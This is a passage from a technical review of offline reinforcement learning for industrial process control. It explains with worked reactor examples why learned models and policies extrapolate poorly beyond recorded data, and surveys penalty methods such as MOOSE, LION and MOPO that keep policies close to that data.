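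The usual remedy is excitation, a deliberate variation $e$ added to the action. With $u=-0.7x+e$, the next state becomes $0.5x+be$. Setting $e=1$ shifts the next state by 1 in one plant and by 0.5 in the other, which reveals $b$ and therefore $a$. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) samples such a signal from a distribution the user designs. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) proves that random perturbations of a stabilising policy provide the needed excitation for a class of smooth nonlinear plants whose equations are known except for their coefficients.

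Estimating $b$ from small nudges is slow. If the plant's own random noise is ten times as large as the excitation, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 steps. Larger nudges work faster but push the plant further from where its operators want it. In *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), a simulated robot strayed visibly further from its intended path when the researchers raised the standard deviation of the excitation from 10 to 50. Schoellig and colleagues note that safety constraints can rule out exciting a system freely. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) points out that an unstable plant can't run without a controller during data collection, and that the controller's reactions to unmeasured disturbances then bias the fitted model.

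Ordinary records sometimes contain useful variation, such as the randomly scaled controller gains in the start-ups of Durkin and colleagues. In the two-plant example, adding some runs with $u=-0.5x$ would be enough to distinguish the plants, because the next state would be $0.7x$ in one and $0.6x$ in the other. But such variation stays within the recorded region, and for a nonlinear plant it does not establish how the plant behaves outside that region.

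### Models that agree inside the data

In an invented reactor, heat release doubles with every 10 K rise in temperature, and the records cover 340 to 344 K. If the heat release at 340 K is 1, it is 1.32 at 344 K. A straight line through these two points stays within about 1% of the true curve between them, but at 370 K the line gives 3.4 and the true value is 8.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate how well any test on the recorded range can tell two such candidates apart. If the candidates differ by a root-mean-square gap $\varepsilon$ over $n$ independent measurements with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then for at least one of them the probability of a correct verdict is no more than

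$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the reactor, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.008. With 100 measurements and noise of 0.05, the limit is 79%. With 1,000 measurements it is over 99%, so more data can expose the straight line. However, a third candidate might follow the true curve exactly up to 344 K and then bend upwards because a side reaction starts at 350 K. For that one $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the limit stays at 50%, a coin toss, however many measurements there are.

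When several functions fit the training data equally well, an assumption about the function's form decides between them. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on simulated chemistry in which the reaction rate depends on the product of two concentrations. They trained models on concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2 and tested them outside that range, between 0 and 2. An ordinary network had an error of 0.5% inside the training range and 24.4% outside it. Linear regression with the product as an input had an error of 0.0% both inside and outside. A network given the same product still had an error of 16.9% outside, because its form did not restrict it to using the product linearly.

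Assuming the wrong functional form can produce far larger errors than assuming none. The same researchers compared $x^2$ with $4^{x-1}$, which nearly coincide between 1 and 2 but reach 100 and 262,144 at $x=10$. When the data came from $x^2$, a regression that assumed a power law had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10, compared with 85% for a plain network and more than 9,999% for a regression that assumed an exponential. On a task with four interacting periodic inputs, supplying the right transformation for only some of them also gave larger errors than supplying none.

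Engineers who have several candidate forms for a model can hold back the data nearest the edge of the recorded range and see which form predicts them best. In 300 trials on a sine wave, where the candidates included the right form, this method always selected it, whereas ordinary cross-validation, which holds back data from the whole range, selected it 81% of the time. For a plant, the held-back data also lie inside the safe operating limits, so the method can't detect a reaction that begins beyond them.

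Theorists disagree somewhat about how pessimistic to be about extrapolation. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes the poor extrapolation of flexible models to how little they assume about the process behind the data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) reports that trained networks often generalise well much further from their data than pessimistic guarantees suggest, and derives how far stable extrapolation is possible for functions of a given regularity. These positions are compatible, since regularity is itself an assumption about the process, and a plant's records cannot confirm that assumption beyond the recorded region.

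### Straight lines from ReLU networks

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at folds. Training places the folds where they help fit the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that the outermost pieces extend indefinitely because there is nothing to fit beyond the data.

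That argument alone doesn't say how soon the last fold comes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that it comes quickly. Start at the origin of the input space, which is usually the centre of the data after scaling, and move outwards in a direction $v$. For a trained network $f$, there is a slope $\beta_v$ such that

$$\left|\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right|<\epsilon$$

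for any step $h>0$ once the distance $t$ is of order $1/\epsilon$. The theorem covers networks with two layers, trained on squared error in an idealised limit where the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitesimal steps. In experiments on ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions just outside the data. The networks accordingly failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

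If the true function is linear, the straight line can be correct. Xu and colleagues prove that the network then converges to the true function everywhere, provided the data extend in every direction from the origin. They found much larger errors when they held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign. Closed-loop records easily break this condition. In the two-plant example, all pairs of state and action lie on a single line, and the coolant temperature in Durkin's reactor barely varied.

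Small changes to a network can stop it from extrapolating in a straight line. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) cite an earlier result that networks of tanh units, which level off for large inputs, tend towards a constant. In their own experiments, building periodic units into a network didn't ensure that it would continue a periodic signal. Even a single-unit network trained on a signal of its own form rarely learned the right frequency.

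In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) study layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer to a fixed mean and spread. They prove that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the expected output bounded for every input, whereas without one the expected output grows without limit for some datasets. They also trained finite networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. Networks with and without normalisation both explained about 60% of the variation among small proteins, but among large ones they explained 50% with normalisation and 31% without. They stress that a bounded prediction need not be correct, and that a straight-line extrapolation would be better on data with a real linear trend.

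### Constants from trees and prior means from Gaussian processes

A regression tree splits the range of each input at thresholds and returns the average of the training targets in each cell. The outermost cells have no outer edge, so once an input passes the last threshold, increasing it further doesn't change the prediction. The same is true of methods that add many trees together, such as XGBoost. XGBoost was as good as any method on small proteins, but on the large ones it explained 27% of the variation, slightly less than the plain network.

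A Gaussian process makes its default explicit. The engineer supplies a nominal model $\hat f_n$, which may be a physical equation or simply zero, and a kernel $\kappa$ that states how strongly the values at two inputs should resemble each other. In the notation of Schoellig and colleagues, the prediction at a state and action $z$ is

$$\hat f_n(z)+K_z^\top(K+\Sigma^w)^{-1}\Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ holds the nominal model's errors on the training data, $K$ the kernel values between training inputs, $K_z$ those between the training inputs and $z$, and $\Sigma^w$ the noise. With the usual kernels, resemblance fades with distance. Far from the data $K_z$ approaches zero, the correction disappears and the nominal model remains. For a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 5 K, the kernel value between 344 K and 370 K is about one millionth.

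Far from the data, a Gaussian process's predicted variance, $\kappa(z,z)-K_z^\top(K+\Sigma^w)^{-1}K_z$, rises to $\kappa(z,z)$, the value the engineer assumed before seeing any data. A variance near this value therefore indicates that the model is operating outside its data, and an ordinary network provides no such indication. The variance is reliable only if the kernel is well chosen. Schoellig and colleagues show a terrain model in which badly chosen kernel settings give overconfident predictions across a gap in the measurements.

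### Drift towards the average

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report a pattern that seems to contradict straight-line extrapolation. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photos, or sketches in place of photos. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved towards a constant close to the best single prediction a network could make if it ignored the input. For squared error, that prediction is the average training target.

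One explanation is that a trained layer responds strongly only to the few patterns in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output. Those terms alone turned out to produce roughly the best constant guess.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Inputs designed to fool a digit classifier produced stronger signals than normal images and moved its predictions away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blur had the expected effect, but speckled noise raised the predicted age. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

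The conflict with Xu and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two groups moved away from the data in different ways. Kang and colleagues used unfamiliar patterns such as sketches, whose pixel values are no larger than a photograph's, while Xu and colleagues made the inputs larger and larger. The networks in Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis show the behavior that each group reports. They are ReLU networks without bias terms in the hidden layers, so doubling the input exactly doubles the signal, and the analysis avoids this growth by limiting the size of the inputs. Ziomek and colleagues reconcile the results in a similar way. They find that with very many inputs of moderate size, the kernel that describes a wide ReLU network is nearly constant, even though most of the space of such inputs is far from any data.

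A plant that overheats more closely resembles the case studied by Xu and colleagues, because it has a handful of sensors and one of them moves beyond its recorded range. A policy that uses the past fifteen observations has more inputs, but in a sustained rise those fifteen temperatures increase together. Reversion to the average is more plausible for a controller that works from camera images.

### The invented reactor at 370 K

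For the reactor whose heat release doubles every 10 K, these defaults give very different answers.

| Behaviour beyond 344 K | Typical of | Predicted heat release at 370 K |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ReLU network | 3.4 to 3.7 |
| Value at the edge of the data | Tree ensemble | 1.3 |
| Average recorded value | Network that reverts to a constant | 1.2 |
| Nominal model of zero | Gaussian process | 0 |
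| *True value* | | *8* |

The straight line gives 3.4 if it follows the average slope of the data and 3.7 if it follows the slope at 344 K. Every default is too low, and underestimating heat release is dangerous for a reactor that might run away. If the heat release levelled off above 350 K because the reactants ran out, the straight line would be too high and would make a policy unnecessarily cautious. The records from 340 to 344 K don't show which case applies. A known limit on how fast heat release can change with temperature would at least bound the error.

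Suppose the cooling jacket removes heat in proportion to the difference between tank and coolant temperature, and coolant at 334 K balances the reaction at 340 K, so a difference of 6 K removes one unit of heat. At 370 K the reaction releases 8 units, so the coolant must be below 322 K to cool the tank. If a model predicts only 3.4 units, coolant below about 350 K appears to be enough. A policy trained in that model could choose coolant at 345 K, for which the model predicts a falling temperature, but the real reactor would produce almost twice as much heat as the jacket removes.

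### Defaults in a policy's actions

A policy network also extrapolates, and its output goes straight to the valves. Suppose the recorded controller lowered the coolant from 334 to 330 K as the tank warmed from 340 to 344 K, and a network learned to imitate it. At 370 K, a policy that extends this straight line sets the coolant to 304 K, which is cold enough to stop the tank from heating up. A policy that holds the edge value sets it to 330 K, and one that reverts to the average sets it to 332 K. In both cases the tank keeps heating up. Straight-line extrapolation, which was dangerous in the dynamics model, is therefore safe in this policy. It would not be safe if the recorded controller had reacted a quarter as strongly, because the line would then reach only 326.5 K.

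Many policy networks end in a function such as tanh that keeps each action within its permitted range. If the input to that function keeps rising or falling linearly outside the data, the action soon reaches one end of the range. The slope at the edge of the data determines whether that end is full cooling or full heating, but that slope was fitted during training only for its effect inside the data.

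Kang and colleagues show how to choose the default deliberately. In their image-labelling task, a policy earns 1 for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for any fixed label is $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option and selected the option with the highest predicted reward. As the images became noisier, the predictions drifted towards these averages and the policy abstained more often. The predictions of a standard classifier, trained only to name the right label, drifted towards the average mix of labels, and it almost never abstained.

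The rewards made the policy cautious. If the penalty for a wrong label were less than 1/9, guessing would have a positive average reward, and the same drift would make the policy guess. A plant's records are closer to the case where guessing is rewarded. They come from calm operation, in which ambitious settings earned good rewards and a shutdown only lost production, so a policy that falls back on average rewards would keep the plant running. This is an inference from the image experiments, since Kang and colleagues leave the behaviour of imitation learning and Q-learning on unfamiliar inputs to future work.

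With a Gaussian process, the engineer can set the default directly. A nominal model of zero heat release is convenient, but it is the worst choice in the table for this reactor. A nominal model in which heat release doubles every 10 K would return 8 at 370 K, but that number would come from the engineer's knowledge of chemistry, and the engineer could not use the records to confirm or correct it.

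## How a trained policy comes to leave the recorded region

Training can lead a policy out of the recorded region because it favours actions whose value is poorly known. Small errors or outside events can also push a running plant into states that are not in the records. The policy's outputs there are arbitrary, and the more often it goes there, the more harm they can do.

### Maximising a noisy estimate

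Take a critic that rates 100 equally good actions. Its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, so it does not overrate actions on average. A policy, however, takes the action with the highest rating, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about 25. The policy therefore expects 25 more than it will get. With 10 actions the excess is about 15 and with 1,000 it is about 32, so a more thorough search leads to a larger disappointment. In general, for a critic without average bias,

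$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \hat Q(s,a)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the true value.

When all errors are equally large, choosing the action with the highest estimate does no harm in the example, because all the actions are equally good. It does harm when errors are larger for actions outside the data. Suppose 90 of the actions are recorded and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 10 are unrecorded and have errors with a standard deviation of 10. An unrecorded action then has the highest estimate more than 99% of the time. Even if the true value of every unrecorded action is 5 lower than that of the recorded ones, an unrecorded action is still chosen about 92% of the time. More records of the same kind don't help. Perfect estimates for the 90 recorded actions would raise that figure to more than 97%, because errors would no longer push some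 of those estimates above their true values.

In Durkin and colleagues' reactor, 117 of the 121 possible whole-degree coolant settings lie outside the recorded range. A network's errors at neighbouring temperatures are similar, so the search has far fewer than 121 independent chances to find an overestimate. But if a smooth critic's estimate happens to slope upwards at the edge of the data and continues in a straight line, its highest rating will be at the far end of the actuator's range.

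In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner that overrates an action would try it, get a poor reward and lower its estimate. *Policy Regularization for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, 2023) points out that offline learning has no such correction.

### Training a critic on its own predictions

The critic of Chan and colleagues learns from recorded returns, so this selection error enters only when the policy picks an action. Most critics learn from targets that contain their own estimates, a practice known as bootstrapping. For a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$, the update is

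$$\hat Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\,\underbrace{\hat Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)}_{\text{may query an unrecorded action}}.$$

Each record contains a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, but the new policy $\pi$ chooses the action in $s'$, possibly an action that no operator ever took there. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training then corrects the critic only at recorded state-action pairs, while the targets depend on values that no update corrects.

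*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard result that repeating this update converges to the policy's true values. The result assumes that the critic is a table with one entry for each state-action pair and that each round updates every entry. Plant records allow updates to only a small part of the table.

If every update adds a constant bias of 1, the error after $k+1$ updates is $e_{k+1}=1+\gamma e_k$. Starting from zero, this gives

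$$e_k=\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

At a discount of 0.99, the error is 63 after 100 updates and 95 after 300, and it approaches 100. In the limit, the critic values actions as if the plant gave an extra reward of 1 at every step. At a discount of 0.97, which Swazinna and colleagues use for the Industrial Benchmark, the limit is 33. Selecting the best-rated action can add a much larger bias. If every update picks the best-rated of 100 equally good actions, and the ratings have new random errors with a standard deviation of 10 each time, the limit at a discount of 0.99 is almost 2,500.

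The error from a constant bias levels off, but with a neural network the error can keep growing. Raising the estimate for a recorded action usually also raises the estimates for similar unrecorded actions, which feed back into the next target. If the network always rates the policy's unrecorded action 2% above the recorded one, each update multiplies the estimate by $0.99\times1.02\approx1.01$, and 1,000 updates multiply it by about 17,000. Sims and colleagues saw this kind of exponential growth in a simulated walking robot. The critic's estimates implied rewards of around $10^8$, but the rewards in its training data stayed below 10.

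Swazinna describes an experiment by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) with DDPG, a common method that trains a policy network to maximise a critic's output. One DDPG learner acted in a simulated environment, while another learned only from the transitions the first collected. The second performed far worse than the first, even when both trained on the same data.

DDPG also did badly on the Industrial Benchmark. Swazinna and colleagues trained it on records from a mediocre controller without random actions and measured the tenth-percentile return, the return that a tenth of the resulting policies fall below. DDPG scored −960, while BCQ, which also trains a critic but considers only actions close to recorded ones, scored −103. DDPG's score stayed near −960 with up to 80% random actions in the data, and improved to −178 only when all the actions were random. DDPG and BCQ differ in other ways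 too, so bootstrapping may not explain the whole gap.

### Short simulated runs and a perfect model

Several methods use a learned dynamics model to simulate unrecorded actions and give the critic something to learn from. They keep the simulated runs short and start them from recorded states, because prediction errors accumulate in long runs. Sims and colleagues tested such methods on robot simulations, replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. The methods failed completely on most of the tasks, although removing the model error should have improved them.

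A trained policy can leave the recorded region because of errors in the value estimates for states where simulated runs end. Suppose a tank's recorded temperatures reach 62 °C and it can warm by at most 2 °C per minute. In simulated runs of five one-minute steps from recorded states, the temperature can exceed 70 °C only at the last step. The critic uses its value estimate for 71 °C to compute the training target for the preceding state, but no simulated transition starts at 71 °C, so that estimate is never corrected. Sims and colleagues call states that a policy can reach only in the last step of a run "edge-of-reach". During training, the policy appeared to move toward these states, since their values were the most inflated. In a small test environment, correcting the estimates at these states alone was enough to make learning work.

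Sims and colleagues argue that, on the usual robot benchmarks, bootstrapping causes most of the trouble with model-based methods that earlier work blamed on model error. Their argument does not apply to methods that have no critic and instead add up the predicted rewards over a whole simulated run, which depend entirely on the model being right.

### Exploiting a wrong dynamics model

A policy's return inside a model is its true return plus an error. Policy search maximises the sum, so a mediocre policy with a large favourable error can score higher than a good policy whose return the model predicts accurately. The search therefore selects whole policies partly for their errors. Gradient-based training worsens this effect by adjusting thousands of parameters in whatever direction raises the simulated return.

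The equations of the Industrial Benchmark show how large the effect can be. This example fixes the setpoint at 50, moves velocity and gain together, and ignores shift, delays and noise. If the records stop at 50 for both variables, the best recorded reward is −252, and the reward is still rising there by about 2.1 per unit. A model that continues this straight line predicts −146 with both variables at 100, but the true reward there is −1,808 because the operating cost grows exponentially. A policy trained in this model would push both variables to their upper limit, although the true optimum is near 55, with a reward of about −246.

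Swazinna and colleagues limit their models' predictions to the range of recorded values to avoid gross extrapolation errors. In this example, the limit would hold the predicted reward at −252 for every setting above 50. Moving to 100 would no longer raise the predicted reward, but the prediction would also not show that 100 is seven times worse.

In 2020, Swazinna and colleagues warned that a policy may exploit errors in a learned dynamics model, performing very well in the model but very poorly on the real system. Their method, MOOSE, penalises simulated steps that look unlike the data. It scored −83 on the mediocre controller's records, compared with −960 for DDPG. That comparison is weak evidence for model exploitation, because DDPG has no dynamics model to exploit. Their benchmark results also omit the models' predicted returns and any run without the penalty, so they don't show how far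 predicted and actual returns would have diverged without it.

Swazinna's later thesis includes the missing run, a plain model-based search with nothing to keep it near the data. On several datasets with little or no random exploration, the resulting controller performed worse than the one that had produced the records. Swazinna attributes this to the models' errors in parts of the state-action space that the data do not cover.

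*Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a clear industrial example. It tested MOReL, which trains several dynamics models and is supposed to end a simulated run once they disagree too much. On the Industrial Benchmark, runs often continued for hundreds of steps despite this check. On all 13 datasets that contained random actions, the resulting policies drove the plant to an outer edge of its steering range, in most cases without any data from there. Their true returns were all about −327, compared with −60 to −128 for MOOSE. This happened even on the one dataset that consisted entirely of random actions, so varied actions were not enough to prevent the failure.

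MOReL also trains its policy with a value function, so bootstrapping may have contributed. But the edge-of-reach explanation depends on short runs, so it fits badly here. Model error is the more likely cause.

Testing the finished policy in a second, separately trained model would catch some of these errors. Swazinna doubts it would catch the important ones, because the second model also has no data from the unexplored region and is probably just as inaccurate there.

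### Drift during operation

A policy can also leave the data without having been rewarded for it. Consider one that only imitates the recorded controller. In the states that the controller visits, it picks a wrong action with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. Now assume the worst: a single wrong action takes the plant into unfamiliar states, where the policy is wrong at every remaining step. If the first wrong action comes at step $t$ of $T$, it spoils $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

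$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the horizon. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is about 20 wrong steps out of 200, and about 80 out of 400. If the policy recovered after each mistake, the expected numbers would be 0.2 and 0.4.

The argument assumes that the error rate holds only in states the recorded controller visits, that the policy never recovers, and that every wrong step does equal harm. In a reactor that can run away, the last steps do most of the damage, so assuming equal harm is too optimistic. Assuming that the policy never recovers is too pessimistic for many plants, because feedback control exists to correct deviations.

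In the unstable plant from the example of two plants with the same records, $x'=1.2x+u$, a copying error can stay bounded or grow. If a network copies the recorded controller $u=-0.7x$ with a constant error of 0.5, the next state is $0.5x+0.5$. The deviation settles at 1 °C, so the error does not compound. But this depends on the network responding correctly to every deviation that occurs. If the records cover deviations up to 5 °C and the network keeps applying its action at 5 °C, −3.5, to larger deviations, the plant still recovers from a deviation of 17 °C. A deviation of 18 °C grows without limit, although the recorded controller would have corrected it. If the network instead falls back on the average action, which is about zero, it loses control as soon as the deviation passes 5 °C.

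Settings that stay where the last action left them do not return on their own. In the Industrial Benchmark, a policy whose gain action is 0.05 too high raises gain by half a unit per step. Unless the policy reacts to the gain reading, gain moves from the middle of the bounded region of Najib and colleagues to the edge in 40 steps.

Imitation learning researchers call this problem covariate shift. According to Swazinna and colleagues, one remedy is to add noise to the expert's actions during recording, which forces the expert to demonstrate recoveries. On a plant, adding this noise is a form of excitation, so it has the same drawbacks and needs the same permission.

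### Disturbances, feedstock and wear

The plant can also leave the recorded region even when the policy acts as the recorded controller would have. A failed pump or a sudden change in load might push the unstable plant past 17.5 °C in one step, and what happens next depends on how the network extrapolates.

A change in feedstock can move a reactor out of the recorded region more slowly. In the hypothetical reactor, the recorded controller lowered the coolant temperature as the tank warmed, reaching 330 K when the tank was at 344 K. If a new batch of raw material releases twice as much heat at every temperature, 330 K is no longer cold enough, and the tank warms past 344 K even if the policy copies the controller perfectly. If the policy then keeps lowering the coolant temperature along the same line, the tank stabilises at about 346 K, but if it holds the coolant at 330 K, the reactor runs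 away.

Wear can change how the plant responds even when the state and the action both resemble those in the records. A fouled cooling jacket removes less heat at the same tank and coolant temperatures, so the records no longer match the plant's behavior. The first visible sign may be a temperature that the plant would never have reached with a clean jacket.

Benchmarks can hide this kind of departure by holding outside conditions fixed. Swazinna and colleagues kept the Industrial Benchmark's setpoint, its only outside influence, at 70 throughout because they weren't studying transfer to new conditions. Raising it from 70 to 100 would increase the underlying operating cost by 82% at every combination of velocity and gain. A network trained only on data at 70 can't learn from that data how to respond to such a change, so good results at a fixed setpoint are weak evidence of how well a policy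 would control a turbine in changing wind.

### The objection that safe data teach safe behaviour

A policy that purely imitates safe operation can often reasonably be expected to operate safely. It maximises neither a critic nor a simulated return, so it is not subject to selection, bootstrapping or model exploitation. If it copies the controller accurately, the plant recovers from small errors, and conditions stay as they were during recording, the plant should remain roughly within the recorded region. Drift and outside causes can break these assumptions, and imitation of safe data failed in the robot tests of Xue and colleagues.

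The objection fails much sooner for a policy trained to maximise return. Its training objective does not reward resembling the operators. The records affect the policy only through the critic or the dynamics model, and selecting actions by their estimated return is enough to make it prefer one that no operator took. The safety of the recorded actions does not lower the estimate for the unrecorded one, because neither the critic nor the model was trained on an example of it going wrong.

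Plant owners could keep a policy within the recorded region by training it only to imitate the operators, but Swazinna notes that merely copying the recorded behaviour does not improve on it. To get a better controller, they have to let the policy depart at least slightly from what the operators did.

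## Training a policy to stay close to the recorded data

Most offline methods let a policy depart from what the operators did but penalize departures during training. The penalty can depend on how far an action is from the recorded one, how unlikely the operators were to take it, or how uncertain its outcome is. Methods with a critic can instead lower the estimated value of unrecorded actions.

### Weighing distance against reward

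To measure distance, engineers first train a network $\hat\beta$ to imitate the recorded actions. In the version used by Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the policy then runs inside a dynamics model, and training maximises

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\Big[\lambda\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)-(1-\lambda)\,\big\|a_t-\hat\beta(s_t)\big\|^2\Big],\qquad a_t=\pi_\theta(s_t),$$

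where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, scaled to roughly the size of the penalty. At $\lambda=0$ the policy only imitates, and at $\lambda=1$ it only pursues reward.

Najib and colleagues tried a similar loss on a small navigation task. The recorded controller headed for the nearer of two fixed points, but the highest reward was elsewhere. With $\lambda$ at 0, the policy copied this behaviour, and at 0.4 it still headed for the same two points with slight adjustments.

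They still object to the approach because they find it counter-intuitive to trade safety against performance in a safety-critical application. A small calculation supports their objection. If the predicted reward rises by $c$ for every unit added to the action, the policy deviates from $\hat\beta$ by $\lambda c/(2(1-\lambda))$, which is $c/3$ at $\lambda=0.4$. With a true slope of 0.3 the deviation would be 0.1, but if the model wrongly predicts a slope of 1.5, it grows to 0.5. The policy therefore deviates most where the model most overestimates the slope, which is the error the penalty was meant to contain.

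### A permitted zone around the recorded actions

As an alternative, Najib and colleagues propose a penalty that is zero inside a permitted zone. Their behaviour model predicts a normal distribution for each of the $d$ parts of the action, with mean $\mu_i(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i(s)$. An action's score is

$$g(s,a)=\left[\prod_{i=1}^{d}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_i-\mu_i(s))^2}{2\,\sigma_i(s)^2}\right)\right]^{1/d},$$

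which is 1 at the mean and approaches 0 far from it. Training adds a penalty proportional to $\max(\delta-g,\,0)$, so an action that scores above the threshold $\delta$ costs nothing.

With a single action and a threshold of 0.5, any value within $\sqrt{2\ln 2}\approx1.18$ standard deviations of the mean passes. The allowed range is ±0.24 around the mean in a state where the recorded actions have a standard deviation of 0.2, and ±0.47 where the standard deviation is 0.4. The policy therefore has more freedom where the old controller varied its actions more.

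The zone can be wider than it sounds. For example, the technician-like controller of Najib and colleagues steers every variable towards 50. If a third of its actions are uniformly random, the other two thirds are full steps upwards when velocity is well below 50. A normal distribution fitted to this mixture has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so every action from about 0 to 1 passes. The policy is then allowed to hold velocity at 20, although the controller only passed through that value on its way up. Averaging over several actions also loosens the limit, because one of the three steering actions can be two standard deviations from its mean if the other two are exactly at theirs.

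The penalty soon levels off outside the zone. With one action and a threshold of 0.5, it is 0.37 at two standard deviations, 0.49 at three and 0.50 at five. A large enough predicted reward can outweigh it, and once the policy is far outside the zone, the penalty gives almost no training signal for moving it back. The weight on the penalty must therefore be large from the start.

In the first round of training on the technician-like controller's data, a policy with this penalty reduced the average cost from 234.0 to 199.8. Najib and colleagues ran no comparison without the penalty, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. (They went on to repeat the training with newly collected data.)

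### MOOSE and unfamiliar combinations

MOOSE, published by Swazinna and colleagues in 2020, instead measures whether a combination of state and action resembles the recorded data. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. The autoencoder is less accurate on combinations unlike those in the data, so its error is a rough measure of how rare a combination is. Policy training adds up this error over each simulated run and weighs the total against the predicted return with the same kind of $\lambda$.

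Because the measure includes the state, it also penalizes a sequence of ordinary actions that leads to an unfamiliar state. The policy can depart from the old controller's usual action, as long as the action it takes appears often enough in the records. The method assumes that the dynamics model's errors shrink as combinations of state and action become more common. As a second precaution, it shifts the predicted return towards the lowest prediction among several models.

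The researchers tested MOOSE on the sixteen Industrial Benchmark datasets, each 100,000 steps long and recorded with a different mix of controller and random actions. The bad controller pushes all three steering variables towards 100, the mediocre one holds them near 25, and the good one, labelled "optimised", came from earlier reinforcement learning.

MOOSE had the best tenth-percentile return on 14 of the 16 datasets. On the mediocre controller's data, its score improved from −83 without random actions to −69 with 80% random actions. On the bad controller's data, it improved much more, from −322 without random actions to −126 with only 20% and −73 with 80%. Without random actions, the bad controller's data contains no good behaviour for a policy to stay close to. MOOSE lost to BRAC on this dataset, one of its two losses. BRAC, a critic-based method that also penalises deviation from the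 recorded behaviour, scored −266. On the optimised controller's data, MOOSE scored about −60 whatever the share of random actions.

These scores measure operating cost and wear. The benchmark has no limit that a policy can violate, so the scores are evidence that staying near the data helps performance, but only indirect evidence about safety.

### LION and the operator's dial

Every method so far has a setting for how closely the policy must follow the data, and engineers can't tune it without running the policy. LION, a method by Swazinna and colleagues, therefore gives this setting, $\lambda$, to the policy network as an additional input, which lets the operator change it at any time without retraining. During training, each simulated run uses a randomly drawn $\lambda$, mostly close to 0 or 1, so a single network learns behaviours ranging from imitation to free optimisation.

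On 13 of the same 16 datasets, some value of $\lambda$ matched or beat the best earlier method, and on the other three the results were close. As $\lambda$ rose, the distance from the old controller's actions grew steadily, and performance usually climbed to a single peak and then fell. An operator can therefore search for a good value of $\lambda$ in small steps.

The researchers suggest starting at 0, checking that the policy reproduces the familiar behaviour, and raising $\lambda$ by 0.05 at a time until performance drops. They calculated where this would end on three datasets:

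| Records | Final $\lambda$ | Return with LION | Return with MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad controller, 40% random | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre controller, no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
| Optimised controller, 60% random | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

MOPO, which penalises uncertainty, did worse under the same kind of search. It requires training a separate policy for each penalty strength, and neighbouring strengths often produced very different behaviour.

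The procedure still has to go past the best setting to find it. With the mediocre controller's records, the operator learns that 0.2 is best because 0.25 performs worse on the running plant. Going too far only slightly reduces the reward in a benchmark, but in a reactor the first sign of trouble could come too late to prevent damage by lowering the setting, especially if the damage is slow wear that doesn't show in the day's performance.

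### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

A penalty can also target the model's ignorance directly. Several dynamics models trained on the same records tend to agree where data are plentiful and to differ where they are scarce. Training then uses the reduced reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-c\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures the uncertainty and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $c=1$, an action with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1 beats one with a predicted reward of 14 and an uncertainty of 6. Unlike a distance penalty, this one costs nothing if the new action's outcome is well known.

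Epistemic uncertainty is hard to measure separately from the plant's own noise. In *A cGAN Ensemble-based Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Model for Offline Model-based Optimization*, Feng (2022) points out that MOPO's penalty uses the spread of predicted outcomes, which is also large for familiar but noisy operation. Feng instead trains several networks that each generate a range of plausible outcomes, and deducts more from the reward the more these ranges differ. An action gets an extremely low reward if the overall spread exceeds anything normal for recorded inputs.

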